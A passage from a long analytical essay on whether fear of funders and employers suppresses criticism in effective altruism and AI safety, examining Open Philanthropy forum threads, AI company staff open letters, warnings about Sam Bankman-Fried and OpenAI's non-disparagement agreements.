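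A second objection came from the anonymous writer whose review of *The Anti-Politics Machine*, a book about a failed development project in Lesotho, had prompted Alexander's essay. The reviewer explained that general critiques in development economics often summarise particular failures that specialists already know about, while an outsider who has not read about them sees only the generality. Whether a critique seems sweeping or specific therefore depends partly on what the reader knows, and a newcomer to AI safety could easily misjudge a post in the same way.

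### Deep critiques that fail because they are weak

Several readers of ConcernedEAs suggested that deep critiques are poorly received simply because many of them are bad. One wrote that the group seemed to assume that effective altruists dismiss anti-capitalist and post-colonial arguments out of closed-mindedness, when the arguments might be weak. He also asked whether the group wanted effective altruists to be as open to critics on the right, such as Richard Hanania, who had attacked the movement for being too "woke".

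Another commenter gave the example of "Against Effective Altruism", an essay by the philosopher Alice Crary that describes the movement's practice of earning a lot of money in order to give it away as a textbook case of moral corruption. He thought Crary mostly assumed that the anti-capitalist case was correct, and he doubted that any movement would enthusiastically fund people who called it corrupt. But he wanted at least some engagement with her criticism, in which effective altruists would explain clearly why she was wrong.

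If most deep critiques are poor, readers who judged every post purely on its merits would still reject most of them, so we can't simply treat each rejection as evidence of intolerance. Detecting a penalty for depth would require comparing deep and shallow critiques of similar quality. But the quality of deep critiques is harder to judge, because they often attack the assumptions of the people best informed about the field, who can easily mistake a strong argument against their life's work for a weak one.

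Effective altruists have accepted some very large changes. One commenter listed moves away from earning to give and towards longtermism and policy work, and thought they happened because powerful people in the movement changed their minds. Another pointed out that Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had questioned whether the present is an unusually pivotal time in history, a premise behind much work on catastrophic risk. If these commenters are right, depth alone does not make a critique risky. MacAskill could safely publish a deep critique because of who he was, and a junior researcher with the same argument might reasonably worry more.

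Weak critiques can also discourage people from publishing stronger ones. A commenter on ConcernedEAs' post had already written a left-wing critique of the movement but said they were "definitely not releasing it in the current climate". They expected readers to lump it in with the group's work and thought people acting in bad faith were using criticism as a weapon. The commenter was, by their own account, self-censoring on a deep question, for reasons that did not involve funders.

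### Research agendas and timelines

Both accounts are about effective altruism in general, so they may not hold for AI safety. Disputes about timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human abilities) are a good place to start because people have them constantly. A researcher who expects human-level AI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2045 can argue about it without either losing anything.

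In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked Open Philanthropy's past forecasts. His post was both deep and specific because it turned a question about timelines into a charge against particular people. Both accounts predict trouble for such a post. People who had worked with the funder pushed back in detail, as Alexander would expect, but this is little evidence of how much a critic risks by writing such a post, because Yudkowsky did not expect the funder's money anyway.

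The best evidence against ConcernedEAs on research agendas comes from Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy official who posts as lukeprog. In late 2024 he wrote that the funder had supported hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed a risk on that scale at all. By his account, even a disagreement this basic with an AI safety funder did not disqualify anyone from support.

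His statement is limited evidence because the figure comes from the funder, and a sceptic may have received a grant for work both sides agreed on, such as measuring how fast AI is improving. Holding a different view is also milder than publishing an attack on the people who hold the usual one. Even so, a grantee who stays silent because she doubts the official premises is probably worrying more than she needs to.

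Alexander's account suggests a distinction between criticizing a line of research and criticizing the particular people who do it. "Interpretability will never keep up with larger models" criticizes the whole study of what happens inside AI systems, and researchers in that field can answer it without embarrassment. "This team has spent $20 million and found little" criticizes specific people. Omega's 2023 critiques were of this second kind, and their writers hid their identities, whereas the candid discussions that Ozzie Gooen noticed among AI safety researchers were about strategies and research directions. Someone who counted all "criticism of AI safety research" together would miss this difference.

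### Criticism of AI companies

People often cite criticism of AI companies as proof that people in the field speak openly. Muehlhauser made a version of this argument. He wrote that several of the funder's grantees regularly criticised the leading companies in their official communications, as did many senior staff at grantee organisations, and that other grantees regularly proposed policies that practically all the leading companies seemed to oppose. He also thought such criticism was too rare.

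Some readers doubted that grantees often criticised AI companies, so he later posted examples a colleague had collected. Another participant asked whether two of the critics were really grantees. One was a journalist at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect and that the list had wrongly included two of its journalists. The other critic worked at ARC, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded but that had avoided its money for a time because of conflicts of interest. Even a funder's own staff can easily mistake an independent critic for one who depends on its money, but the remaining examples still support the modest claim that some grantees criticise AI companies.

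A LessWrong commenter, by contrast, had heard a few people complain that Open Philanthropy made it harder to campaign in public for AI safety policies, "because they are afraid of how it might negatively affect Anthropic". It is unclear from the sentence whether "they" refers to the funder's staff or the campaigners. Another participant, who thought the funder's network prioritized working with AI companies too much, asked whether anyone could share a specific case.

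Both reports could be accurate. "Several" grantees can criticise companies regularly while "a few people" feel unable to, and neither phrase indicates how many people were in a position to speak. The LessWrong comment is about one company, whereas Muehlhauser was writing about AI companies in general. Muehlhauser also mentioned that some recipients may prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to particular AI companies. A grantee might therefore criticise OpenAI freely but hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

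This could be tested by comparing how the same grantees respond when different companies behave similarly. In 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more capable. The revision removed what many people had understood as a commitment to pause development in certain circumstances. Critics objected openly, and in enough detail that an EA Forum author writing soon afterwards saw no need to repeat the objections. If grantees put their names to as many objections to that change as they did when a rival weakened a comparable promise, they are no more reluctant to criticise Anthropic than its rival. If the objections came mostly from people with no grant to lose, the LessWrong commenter may have been right.

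Open Philanthropy grantees who criticise an AI company are usually not dissenting from their funder. Muehlhauser, an official there, wrote that the companies were creating enormous risks to humanity, that their precautions were inadequate, and that people should criticise specific reckless behaviour. A company could refuse to hire a grantee who criticised it, or stop sharing information with her, but her grant would be at little risk. An Anthropic employee who published the same post would be putting her income at more risk. Whether a criticism is safe therefore depends on who makes it, and a researcher sorting posts would have to ask, for each author, whether the people who control that author's income agree with the criticism.

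### What money from Anthropic's staff could change

The income of many critics may soon come from different people. The EA Forum author who skipped the policy revision was more concerned about Anthropic's donors. The company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and a $6 billion share sale and a planned stock market listing would let them and their employees turn shares into cash. The author's argument runs as follows:

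- Effective altruists' concern about AI led some of them to work at AI companies, and the success of those companies made them rich.
- Many will give through advisers and organisations they already know, including AI safety groups.
- Some of those groups evaluate Anthropic or advise governments on how to restrain it.
- Donors will tend to prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation, such as evaluations that feed into its voluntary policies. Groups that want it to stop, such as the campaign PauseAI, will get little.

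This can happen without anyone giving an order, and the author did not accuse anyone of insincerity. The author compared the situation to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the funding makes the institute less able to say that a drug does not work.

The author also raised some good objections. Anthropic's employees disagree with one another, and some may fund the company's critics. Governments and older foundations are spending more on AI safety, which could reduce the new money's influence. A community that funds what it believes in has not necessarily been captured.

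The post makes predictions that can be checked. The author expects that within five years Anthropic shares will supply more than 40 per cent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups recommending binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the rest. The author also expects METR, which tests AI models, to grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it finds government or other non-industry money. The author would admit to being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the groups it funded produced findings that led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Slow growth among groups that recommend binding limits would be ambiguous evidence, because donors might also have found their work unconvincing.

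Suppose Anthropic's staff supplied 40 per cent of a group's $2 million budget, and there were a 3 per cent chance that they would all withdraw their funding if the group attacked the company. The expected loss would be $24,000. But some might well keep giving. Annoying a hundred donors who decide independently is safer than annoying one foundation, so the risk depends largely on whether the staff follow the same few advisers.

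The post scored 33 points. A commenter who had read the Forum for years said that similar posts had appeared about once a month since FTX collapsed, usually scored between 20 and 50, and hardly ever got a reply from anyone powerful. If this impression is accurate, both accounts are incomplete, because readers neither punished these critiques nor enjoyed them much.

### Open letters from AI company staff

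Criticism can look most daring when hundreds of employees sign it together. In July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories.

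The letter is weaker evidence that people in AI speak freely than it first appears. Its signatories work for companies that compete to build more capable systems, and they asked for the means to slow that work down. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. An Anthropic engineer who signed was therefore agreeing with her chief executive. The signatories also addressed their request to a government, asked only for the ability to slow down if that became necessary, and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

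The statement fits Alexander's account well, since it concerned the whole industry and embarrassed nobody in particular. It fits ConcernedEAs' account less well, because slowing AI development would be a very large change. That difficulty goes away if support from senior people makes a deep proposal safe.

The copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir saved on the day of publication (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic's staff, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. Google is many times larger than Anthropic, so its staff were far less likely to sign. They may have been less interested in the subject, or felt less encouraged by their leaders. A chief executive's signature can also put too much pressure on staff to sign. An employee who thought the statement unwise might have signed to be seen agreeing, which would be preference falsification,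 and a colleague who opposed it might have kept quiet. The list doesn't show how common either was.

Of the 1,134 signatories, 267 (about 24 per cent) were anonymous, including people at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. Most of them are very unlikely to have feared that their company's leaders would punish them for that opinion, though an immediate manager might have disagreed. Some may have wanted to avoid journalists or strangers online. The figure gives a rough idea of what share of people will withhold their names even when their leaders agree with them.

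Employees of Google and OpenAI took a greater risk with a different letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which they addressed to their own companies' leaders about a specific decision. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that it urged both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The letter had nearly a thousand signatures, and both companies were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

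The letter is much better evidence that people will dispute a question when doing so is risky. It was specific, it could have affected a valuable contract, and it pressured the people who decide the signatories' pay. But it asked the companies to "continue to refuse", which is gentler than asking them to reverse a decision. The signatories were also safer than a grantee writing alone about the only foundation that supports her field, because a thousand people are hard to punish and AI engineers can usually find another job.

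If about a quarter of the signatures on the letter to Google and OpenAI were anonymous, as on the other letter, then challenging an employer made people no more inclined to withhold their names than agreeing with one did. A much higher share would suggest that many of its signers thought being named could harm them.

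## Three EA Forum threads about the main funder

If any subject in AI safety is risky to dispute, it should be the conduct of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that pays for most of the work. Three EA Forum threads discuss its conduct. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), opened the first in December 2021. Someone who could find few specific criticisms of the funder opened the second in 2023, and its chief executive opened the third in June 2024. People criticise the funder openly in all three threads, and in the first and third they also report that others are afraid to.

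### A paper that some scholars wanted to stop

In "Democratising Risk", Cremer and Kemp argued that existential risk research leaned too heavily on one outlook, which they called the techno-utopian approach. They wanted the field to be more diverse and democratic. The Forum post introducing the paper was mostly about what had happened before they published it.

According to Cremer and Kemp, senior scholars told them privately that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might not get money from its funders, including Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared offending the funders, though they had also assured Cremer and Kemp that the community welcomed criticism. Other readers thanked them for saying what those readers would not dare to write themselves. Some agreed with the arguments but asked not to be named. Cremer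 and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper.

These reports are second-hand, but two people signed them, and the scholars concerned could have recognised themselves and objected. They give no number, so "senior scholars" could mean three people or fifteen, and nobody outside those conversations knows how strongly the scholars expressed their worries.

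Senior people were the frightened ones, although they are usually harder to punish. But a senior scholar often has an institute to keep open. The 3 per cent risk that gave the grantee in the earlier example an expected loss of $6,000 would give a director who hopes for $5 million in grants an expected loss of $150,000, including colleagues' salaries. The director therefore has a reason to discourage other people's criticism as well as her own. A junior author who is willing to take the risk may still come under pressure from someone who isn't.

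Cremer and Kemp wrote that they did not know whether the scholars' fear was warranted, but argued that a field where people felt such fear was in trouble either way. They did not say that a funder had punished anyone.

Two grantmakers replied under their own names. Nick Beckstead, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to the FTX Foundation, wrote that he would not hold the paper against its authors or their institutions in any funding decision. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, agreed and said he was glad the paper was out. He added that whoever had told the authors that funders would be upset did not speak for Open Philanthropy. Aaron Gertler, who had worked on the Forum for CEA and joined Open Philanthropy soon afterwards, argued that the fear was unfounded.

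Gertler's view did not contradict Cremer and Kemp, who had left that question open. If he was right, the scholars had misjudged the funders, and their mistake nearly kept a paper from the public.

The grantmakers' replies deserve some weight, because a funder who makes such a promise in public will look bad if he is caught breaking it. But an applicant would rarely find out, and each man could promise only for himself. Beckstead's foundation collapsed with FTX less than a year later, and Karnofsky eventually left Open Philanthropy. Neither owned the money. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor, wrote in 2024 that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement. That does not mean he would punish a critic, but a scholar who felt reassured in 2021 was relying on employees who could not make promises on the donor's behalf.

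In 2023, the anonymous group ConcernedEAs made a similar claim in an essay that begins *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* The group told readers that many of them probably agreed with much of the essay but had kept quiet to protect their careers and funding. This is weaker evidence than Cremer and Kemp's, because they described conversations they had already had, while ConcernedEAs was guessing what its readers thought. The author of almost any unpopular essay can believe that many readers silently agree.

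### An invitation that drew eight comments

*Criticism Thread: What things should OpenPhil improve on?* invited specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy after its author noticed how few there seemed to be on the EA Forum. The author had been reading about the movement's alleged dislike of deep critiques, and mentioned a recent remark by Moskovitz, the donor, that the Forum served as an appeals board for Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest. Moskovitz evidently felt that complaints reached him there often enough, while the author could hardly find any. Both impressions may be accurate if most of the complaints were in comments on individual grants, where a later reader would not think to look.

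The invitation scored 85 karma and drew eight comments.

The author began with their own criticism. They listed four AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area that had received substantial funding, and alleged that leading people at three of them had personal relationships with Open Philanthropy grantmakers. The author concluded that close connections greatly improved an organisation's chances of funding and seemed "almost necessary", and that living in the Bay Area was a must. They did not blame any individual. As a remedy, they proposed regranting, in which a funder lets a larger pool of people give away parts of its money as they see fit.

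A commenter looked up Open Philanthropy's public grants of at least $1 million for technical AI safety in 2021 and 2022 and found that they totalled about $50.7 million. Professors at many universities received $14.4 million of that, and Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology received another $1.4 million, together about 31 per cent. One of the four organisations on the author's list had received only $265,000. So researchers did not have to live in the Bay Area to get money, although some of the professors may well have lived there.

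The best objection in the thread came from a commenter who drew a diagram in which working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend) leads people both to meet Open Philanthropy's staff and to get its grants. Connections and grants would then be correlated even if the connections didn't help anyone get a grant.

The pattern could be misleading. Suppose a funder supports half of all alignment researchers and nobody else, and ignores personal connections when choosing them.

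| | Know a grantmaker | Funded | Do not know one | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 alignment researchers | 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000 other researchers | 20 | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| All | 80 | 30 (37.5%) | 1,020 | 20 (2%) |

People who know a grantmaker are about 19 times as likely to have a grant, yet an alignment researcher has a 50 per cent chance of having one whether or not they know a grantmaker. To detect favouritism, one would have to compare people whose work is similar in kind and quality but who differ in whom they know. Grants can also create connections, since grantees in Berkeley have shared offices with their funders. None of this shows that Open Philanthropy is free of favouritism. The commenter asked for evidence that could separate the two explanations, and nobody in the thread offered any.

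The objection also applies to stories of retaliation. A researcher whose approach a funder considers unpromising is more likely to be turned down and has more reason to criticise the funder. Critics would therefore be rejected more often than other applicants even if no grantmaker read the Forum. Showing that criticism costs people money requires comparing critics with applicants whom the funder would have rated equally highly.

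Another commenter thought that grantmakers end up dating grantees because they meet few other people. Those who care about AI safety move to Berkeley, go to the same parties and work in the same offices. A rule against funding anyone with such a tie would leave many grantmakers unable to date within their social circle. The commenter also doubted that regranting would help much, since the new regrantors would probably be the people who already received the grants.

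The remaining comments were mild. One person thought that Open Philanthropy's ideas took too long to reach the public, and praised the posts its staff did write. Others asked how it divided money between causes, and whether it had considered leaving the Bay Area. Nobody described their own dealings with the funder.

The thread drew eight comments, which is roughly what one would expect if readers were afraid to speak, but also if they had no strong feelings or disliked the opening post. It had more than ten points of karma for each comment, and that gap could mean that people agreed privately. But the author had opened with claims about the private affairs of named organisations, which might have put off anyone with a different complaint. People with a specific grievance may also prefer to take it to the funder.

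### Good Ventures leaves some areas

A year later, on 14 June 2024, Alexander Berger started a thread that the Forum's *Good Ventures* topic page lists with 213 points and 143 comments. He was passing on an announcement from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. The foundation was leaving several smaller areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one programme, and it did not plan to enter new causes in the near term. It apologised to the grantees and said the decision did not reflect on the value of their work.

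Berger apologised too and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He named only one affected area, research on whether digital minds could matter morally, so commenters had to work out the rest themselves. One of them listed wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and gene editing.

Oliver Habryka, who by then no longer expected Open Philanthropy's money, made the harshest criticisms under his own name:

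- He thought that the combined spending of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", and told Moskovitz that he was causing "pretty huge harm".
- He held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for the concentration of funding. He said its staff had repeatedly discouraged him from working on two projects meant to bring in more donors.
- He suspected that the talk of limited capacity was a euphemism, and that Moskovitz and Tuna simply did not value the areas they were leaving.
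- He said the policy was closer to a blacklist than to a change of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still supported, and yet Open Philanthropy could not give it a grant.

Moskovitz answered at length. He agreed that the field needed more funders, was sorry to hear that staff might have discouraged Habryka, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for lost time. He has since deleted his account, so the Forum now shows his comments as anonymous, but others in the thread address him by name and attribute several of them to him.

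The thread also contains some evidence about criticism that never reached the Forum. One reader could not remember anyone except Habryka expressing frustration with Moskovitz. Another replied that most grantees saw Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as a single source of money, and that he had heard "so much frustration & disappointment" about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. He had criticised it himself. If both were right, people complained about the funder far more in private than in public, though people commonly complain in private about things they would not bother to publish.

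### The remark about a chilling effect

Moskovitz conceded in the thread that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". Someone who read only that sentence could easily take it for a confession that he punished critics.

Moskovitz was talking about Open Philanthropy's staff. He had just told Habryka that they did not all think alike, that as far as he knew nobody had lost a job over the dispute, and that many of them agreed with Habryka and wanted to keep working with him. Habryka's impression was that they felt less free than this suggested. Moskovitz did not work in their office and trusted Habryka's impression more than his own, so he accepted that his decisions must be having this effect. He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it.

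Moskovitz overstated his evidence when he wrote "empirically", because he had not surveyed the staff or spoken to anyone who had kept quiet. He was relying on Habryka, the field's most persistent critic of the funder, so his concession and Habryka's account are not two independent pieces of evidence. The decisions in question were about which areas to fund. They might frighten an employee who liked an area the donor had dropped, but they were not penalties for anything the employee had said.

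Moskovitz's concession is still some evidence that people are afraid of him, since a donor has good reason to deny this and he found it believable enough to accept in public. Habryka offered to message him about any chilling effects he noticed later, as long as doing so wouldn't make them worse.

### What the donor did object to

Moskovitz gave grantees better grounds for caution when he explained why he was leaving some areas. He said repeatedly that reputation was only part of the reason, and that his attention, energy and tolerance for stress were more limited than his money. But he felt responsible for what grantees did with his money, and he did not want to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" with it.

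He blamed the rationalist community, the circle around LessWrong, for accepting people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something unusual. He had tried to handle the problem grant by grant but could not predict which grants would cause trouble, so he decided more broadly. He no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, "even if it seems to have positive EV", that is, even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm on average.

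Part of his reasoning came from experience. In 2019, his foundation funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney, in work unrelated to the grant. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, and a public statement clarifying the connection helped only a little. He had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose the grants, which might have protected him from blame. His team told him this was naive because the public would hold him responsible whoever chose them.

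A donor is entitled to decide what he funds, but this donor's own comments show that some speech can cost a grantee money. A researcher with no complaint about Open Philanthropy might reasonably decline to invite a notorious speaker, avoid a taboo subject, or keep some distance from a group the donor dislikes. If she would otherwise have expressed a view on the subject, she is censoring herself for fear of losing money. Someone looking only for missing criticism of funders would overlook this kind of self-censorship.

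A funder that drops a whole community also gives more people reason to worry. A grantee who is judged by her own conduct can protect herself by being careful, but if the funder drops her whole community, she can lose her grant because of something a stranger said at a conference. She then has a reason to want the stranger to keep quiet as well. The senior scholars in 2021 had a similar reason to worry about Cremer and Kemp.

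Habryka argued that this was especially dangerous in AI safety, where nobody yet knows which conclusions will matter. The people he knew who worked on digital minds did so because of their views about how AI would develop. Moskovitz replied that he did care about digital minds and hoped another donor would pay for the work. He also said that such research could lead the public to associate AI safety with the *Terminator* films, but later withdrew the comment because he thought everyone had misunderstood it.

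### Who held back in the thread itself

Some participants were visibly cautious. A pseudonymous account, conflictaverse, claimed to have heard that Open Philanthropy had told its staff to stop working in the dropped areas instead of encouraging them to look for other donors. The writer would not name any sources because doing so might reveal the writer's identity. Berger, the chief executive, replied that Open Philanthropy was willing to work in those areas if another donor would pay. The writer said this did not match what former grantees had told them, but later became more optimistic.

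Another reader crossed out an angry comment about the effect on animal charities, calling it unkind and apologising to Moskovitz and Berger for any stress. The comment also rested on a mistake, since the budget for farmed animals was not shrinking. The reader left the text visible, so we can see that courtesy and the mistake would explain the retraction without any fear of the funder. If the reader had deleted the comment before posting it, nobody could have told whether fear was the reason.

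Several people asked the critics to be gentler. One pointed out that the main donors to most movements would never spend hours answering complaints in a comment section. These requests were reasonable, but a nervous grantee could have taken them as a warning that people would think less of her if she joined in.

One of the mildest criticisms, and one of the most useful, came from a commenter who felt that Open Philanthropy had once tried hard to be frank and now seemed to choose words it could defend later. The commenter didn't think anything was badly wrong, but posted so that others could agree or disagree and everyone would get a better idea of how widespread the feeling was. In Kuran's theory, people hide their opinions partly because they don't know how many others share them, and a comment like this is an easy way to find out.

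The clearest first-hand account of self-censorship came from Moskovitz, even though he could not lose a grant. He refused to give details of particular decisions because he expected people to use them to attack him. He wrote that the attitude in effective altruism was "give an inch, fight a mile", and he chose to be less open as a result. Later, after several people had reduced his reasons to a concern about public relations, he said that speaking up had been a mistake and that he would stop. He then apologised for getting frustrated.

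Ozzie Gooen, who had written in 2023 that funders made him nervous, told Moskovitz he was sad to hear this and suggested that professional coaches might be worth paying for, even at $10 million. He also said he knew many people who avoided posting anything important on the Forum because of other readers, since the most upset might be the ones to reply and votes could be frightening.

Some grantees who had lost funding discussed it calmly. A few months after the announcement, someone at Rethink Priorities wrote on the Forum that Good Ventures had been funding much of the organisation's work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another donor had agreed to support the insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure funding. The writer did not attack the decision. Perhaps the writer felt no resentment, or perhaps Rethink Priorities had decided to be diplomatic because it might want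 Open Philanthropy's money for other work.

### The areas that reopened

In October 2025, Berger posted an update in the same thread saying that Good Ventures was now willing to support Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy and a few smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-term future. Berger did not think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors.

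Habryka and others had objected publicly to the loss of digital minds research, and sixteen months later the funder reversed that part of the decision. Berger did not say why Good Ventures had changed its mind, and interest in the subject could have grown for other reasons, so the reversal does not establish that the criticism worked. It does show that open attacks on the decision did not prevent the funder from moving towards the critics' position.

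The update also confirms that the political leaning of AI policy work had affected what Good Ventures would support. A conservative policy researcher who kept her opinions to herself before October 2025 might have had a real reason to worry, even if the funder had no objection to criticism of its own decisions. The update did not restore support for the rationalist community, so a grantee who worried in 2024 about being associated with that community had little new reason to relax.

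### Why attacks and reports of fear appear together

Cremer and Kemp's paper and Habryka's comments are signed attacks on a powerful funder, and each would count as openness in a tally of critical posts. But Cremer, Kemp and Habryka are also the main witnesses to other people's fear. Anyone who cites them as proof that nobody is afraid has to explain why they say that others are.

People who are afraid to criticise a funder tend to confide in someone who has already criticised it. When that person publishes, the criticism and the reports of fear appear in the same post. If no one had dared to write that post, readers would have seen neither.

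Critics may also overestimate the fear for the same reason. Habryka probably has the opposite problem from the comfortable funders Michael Plant described, because frustrated employees who agree with him have more reason to talk to him than contented ones do. If 10 of 100 employees were afraid to speak and 8 of them told Habryka, while only 4 of the other 90 discussed the subject with him, two thirds of the people he heard from would be afraid. He could accurately report what he had heard and still give readers the wrong idea of the whole office.

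One honest account of what someone felt is enough to support a report of fear. Retaliation is harder to establish because it requires showing what someone else decided and why.

| What retaliation would require | "Democratising Risk", 2021 | *Criticism Thread*, 2023 | Good Ventures thread, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder knew of the criticism | Yes, Karnofsky replied | Not established | Yes, Moskovitz and Berger replied |
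| The critic then lost money | Nobody reported it | Nobody reported it | Lightcone was already cut off |
| The critic would have got the money by keeping quiet | No evidence | No evidence | Moskovitz gave other reasons |

Habryka's case comes closest to showing retaliation, because he had criticised Open Philanthropy for years before the funding stopped. But Moskovitz's stated reasons would have excluded Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, even if Habryka had never criticised him. A donor who wanted to get rid of a critic could give the same reasons, so they do not disprove retaliation, but they make the loss of funding poor evidence for it.

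Habryka told Moskovitz that he was doing great harm, and Moskovitz replied with patience and some humour. His reply is not strong evidence that it is safe to criticise him, because Habryka no longer had a grant for him to take away. A better test would be a current grantee who said the same things under her own name a month before a renewal. If the funder then renewed her grant, that would reassure other grantees more than any promise in a comment section.

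## Silences that later came to light

Sometimes the truth about an organisation comes out years later, and people can then check who knew it while the forums were arguing about something else. This has happened with the warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's exit agreements, and OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark. In each case, people knew something important and did not post it. Some feared for their careers, but others had signed a contract, trusted the person concerned, or weren't sure what they had seen.

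### A prize for criticism, shortly before FTX collapsed

In 2022, effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their movement. It drew 341 entries, and the judges split $120,000 among the best 31. The panel, which included several people affiliated with CEA, gave $5,000 to an anonymous critique of CEA and another $5,000 to the critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice spending that Scott Alexander admired. This would have encouraged anyone who believed that people could safely criticise powerful organisations.

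The pseudonymous entry about cryptocurrency money appeared on 31 August, about ten weeks before FTX collapsed. It argued that a movement relying on Bankman-Fried's donations had a reason to protect his reputation, and that members might censor themselves as a result, "conscious or not". It also criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, for praising him without treating his donations as a conflict of interest. The author had no connection with the movement and no funding from it.

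The entry was one of 310 that won no prize, so its failure is poor evidence that the judges wanted to suppress it. One of the judges later publicly recommended it as a warning about an important risk, while disagreeing with some of its claims. The entry raised the possibility of a scandal without claiming knowledge of one.

About a month before FTX collapsed, a blunter critic commented on the contest results, asking whether any of Bankman-Fried's wealth came from fees on scams and money laundering. The commenter then posted a harsher follow-up, which got many downvotes, and deleted it. After the collapse, the commenter reposted the text and admitted to having removed it "out of a bit of cowardice". This was probably the deleted comment that ConcernedEAs mentioned. The admission is a first-hand report of self-censorship about a major donor, though the commenter seems to have been afraid of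 other readers rather than of losing a grant.

### What Bankman-Fried's colleagues knew

People who had worked with Bankman-Fried knew much more than either critic. In April 2018, four executives at Alameda Research, his trading firm, asked him to resign. They wrote in a document prepared for the meeting that he "will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the four left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

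At least three people warned Will MacAskill, a leader of effective altruism, about Sam Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023). Two other leaders, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, also received warnings. The public learned of the dispute over Bankman-Fried's ethics only after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, when Semafor published *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*.

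The colleagues spoke up, taking their complaint to the leaders they thought could act on it, as a polite critic might. Some of the leaders apparently did not believe them. TIME reports that people who heard the complaints played them down as ordinary start-up quarrels or as one person's word against another's. In an email among senior figures, someone wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

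When Elon Musk asked MacAskill in 2022 whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!" That would be preference falsification if he privately believed the warnings about Bankman-Fried, but nothing in TIME's account shows that he did, and he may have trusted an old friend.

MacAskill also had a reason to want the warnings to be wrong. In 2022, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, which Beckstead ran, gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. Someone who had worked closely with MacAskill blamed greed for access to the money, but this is a guess about other people's motives. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way.

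One person's account supports the claim that fear kept people quiet. An early Alameda employee saw how Bankman-Fried behaved and said nothing. The employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence in effective altruism, strengthened by his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people from speaking out, especially if they hoped to work for the movement's organisations. The employee was describing people in general, but it is reasonable to think they were partly explaining their own silence.

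Hindsight makes the silence look worse than it was. Nobody who gave warnings in 2018 and 2019 said they had warned of a specific crime or foreseen a fraud on this scale, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019. A forum post from 2018 could have reported that a manager was dishonest and kept poor accounts, which would still have helped a charity decide whether to rely on his money.

### What OpenAI's former staff had signed

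In early 2024, readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum criticised OpenAI freely, but they often had to guess what was happening there. William Saunders, who had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, posted that he had resigned in February. When someone asked why he was posting about it, he replied, "No comment." A reader guessed that he had signed an agreement he was not allowed to mention. In another thread, someone suggested that OpenAI might lose staff because it had changed its charter to permit military work, then accepted a correction that the charter had not changed.

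On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had departing employees sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. That equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

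If a former employee had $2 million in vested equity and thought that criticising OpenAI carried a 3 per cent chance of losing it, the expected loss would be $60,000. That is ten times the expected loss of the grantee who hoped for $200,000 from a foundation. The real gap was probably larger, because OpenAI had put its threat in writing.

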